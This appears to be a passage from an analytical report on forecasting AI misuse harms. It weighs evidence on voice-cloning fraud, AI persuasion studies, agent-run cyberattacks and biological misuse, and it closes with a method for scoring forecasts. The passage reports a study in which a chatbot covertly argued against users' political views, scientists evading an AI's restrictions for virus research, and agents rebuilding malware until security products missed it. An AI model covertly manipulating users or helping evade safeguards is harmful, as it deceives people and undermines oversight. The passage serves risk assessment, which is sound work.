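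OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does specify a scale of harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The company judges those risks through a "holistic" process and gives no probability for harm on that scale. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had critical cyber capabilities, which again concerns what the model can do.

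Even ability is becoming harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic also rates some risks in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from AI systems acting against human intentions from "very low" to "low", but no later event could show which rating was right.

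### Persuasion, cyberattacks and biological misuse

The entries below are judgements, based on the evidence in this section and on the fraud and election records.

| | Voice-cloning fraud | Political persuasion | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Many criminals | Campaigns, states, AI companies | Many criminals and states | Very few |
| Limiting step | Matching voices to victims; collecting money | Getting people into a long conversation | Skilled labour, which AI now supplies | Laboratory skill, materials and intent |
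| Speed of feedback | Days for a victim, a year for totals | Slow; small shifts are invisible | Hours for theft; spying may stay hidden | Almost none, because attacks are so rare |
| Worst case | Tens of millions of dollars per fraud | A changed national election | Billions of dollars, or failed essential services | A pandemic |

Political persuasion is the AI capability most similar to voice cloning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional fundraisers in typed conversations. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters on a 100-point scale. It also raised 21 pence per person for charity out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers. Its advantage came from the volume of information it could deliver, and disappeared when the researchers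 limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. AI might have no such advantage on the telephone, where it can't usefully talk much faster than a person.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, typically for 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use by giving 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

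Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Forty per cent of the people with the stealth chatbot never saw it mention the subject, although the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. The stealth instruction raised the share who met its argument by 51 percentage points. If all of those people had moved as much as they would in an open conversation, the average effect would have been

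0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

The actual average effect was 0.034, in a unit based on how widely opinions vary. Limited reach roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of a passing mention cut it about fivefold again. A forecast based only on the open conversation would therefore have been ten times too high. But Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

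Cyberattacks look less like voice cloning because AI now does several steps of the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

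Anthropic uses a definition of uplift similar to the one in this report, but it describes the speed, scale and depth of each attack without estimating the harm that would have occurred anyway. It also chose its most notable cases, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are.

AI working alone did less well in a controlled test. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial in which 40 people tried to break into a test network, half of them with an AI coding agent. When run by itself, the same agent failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. The volunteers and the agent had to attack the network they were given, whereas a criminal can look for the weakest of thousands. One of the criminals in Anthropic's account downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. A trial with a fixed target leaves out this increase in attempts, which also made cloning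 profitable in the earlier example of automated scam calls.

For biological misuse, there are almost no attacks to count. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists evaded its restrictions to get help with research on viruses or toxins, but it does not assert that they intended harm. In a bird flu project, Anthropic judged that its weaker models had mainly given clerical help. These cases show that people doing potentially dangerous research want to use AI, but not how many people want to use it for an attack.

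The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that hands-on skill still limits novices. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial partly supports their argument, since five novices completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance, but they had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

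### One case and rare disasters

A single case is very little evidence about AI warnings in general. Suppose someone considers every possible share of exaggerated misuse warnings, from 0 to 100 per cent, equally likely. One exaggerated warning should raise their best estimate of that share from 50 to 67 per cent, but the 95 per cent range would still run from 16 to 99 per cent. Even this assumes that the case was picked at random, and voice cloning attracts attention partly because the predicted wave of harm is missing. A different case, such as the surge in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, could suggest the opposite lesson.

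Fraud is also unusually easy to learn from because it consists of many small events. The FTC receives more than 30,000 reports of family impostors a year, so a doubling would be obvious within a year or two. A change in the rate of rare disasters would be much harder to detect. If the annual chance of a large human-caused outbreak is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 0.997¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If the annual chance is ten times higher, that figure is still 74 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after a decade without such an outbreak, still give the higher one a 43 per cent chance.

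The harm could still be far larger on average. In the forecasters' scenario of fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak in 2028 rises by 0.4 percentage points. If the outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra expected loss for that year would be $4 billion, several times the highest estimate for American family scams with cloned voices.

This is a strong objection to using the voice cloning case to dismiss warnings about pandemics, but it doesn't make those warnings accurate. Years without the predicted harm can't refute a forecast of either 0.3 or 0.003 per cent, so the number has to rest on other evidence.

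### What carries over

Forecasters can still apply the method from this case to other AI capabilities by finding the step that limits attackers and asking whether AI makes it easier. Voice cloning did little for fraudsters who could already pass as a relative, and a more persuasive chatbot does little for a propagandist who can't get people to talk to it. Warnings that rest only on an impressive test of one step therefore deserve less weight. The reduction should be much smaller for cyberattacks, where AI agents find targets, break in and copy the data. For biological misuse, the reduction depends on whether newer models can help with laboratory work, which researchers can test by repeating the trial.

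Another lesson from voice cloning is to start counting cases early, which the FBI did not do with its AI label. Agencies that investigate cyberattacks could start recording now whether AI was involved, how investigators know, and which attempts failed. Velez and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use.

### An old warning as a resolvable forecast

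The FTC's March 2023 warning about family emergency scams didn't say how many more to expect. An analyst who expected a wave could have written the following in April 2023:

> There is an 80 per cent chance that the FTC's Consumer Sentinel data book for 2024, due in 2025, will show between 40,000 and 100,000 reports of family and friend impostors for that year.

The number for 2022 was about 37,000, so the whole range lies above it. One standard way to score such a forecast is

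score = width of the range + 10 × distance of the result from the range

where the distance is zero if the result falls inside. A lower score is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the 20 per cent chance of a miss, so a 90 per cent range would carry a multiplier of 20. The actual number was 34,377.

| Invented forecast | 80% range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wave | 40,000–100,000 | 60,000 | 56,230 | 116,230 |
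| Little change | 30,000–45,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Almost anything | 5,000–200,000 | 195,000 | 0 | 195,000 |

The vaguest forecast scores worst even though it was right, because its range was too wide to be useful, and a forecast of "it could happen" would score even worse. The ranges were set after the result was known, so the scores only illustrate the method. A single result is also weak evidence of a real forecaster's accuracy, since about four in every 20 forecasts with 80 per cent ranges should miss.

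This forecast covers reports rather than uplift. An analyst could get a little closer to forecasting uplift by predicting the number of family impostor reports per 100 business impostor reports, since a general change in people's willingness to report would affect both. That number fell from 9.3 in 2022 to 7.6 in 2024.

The score is almost no help with a rare disaster, because a year without one barely separates a forecast of 0.3 per cent from one of 3 per cent. Forecasters can instead be tested on events that might lead up to the disaster. After learning the laboratory results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. The 15 who had predicted the original trial most accurately had put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 per cent, compared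 with 0.3 per cent for the whole group.
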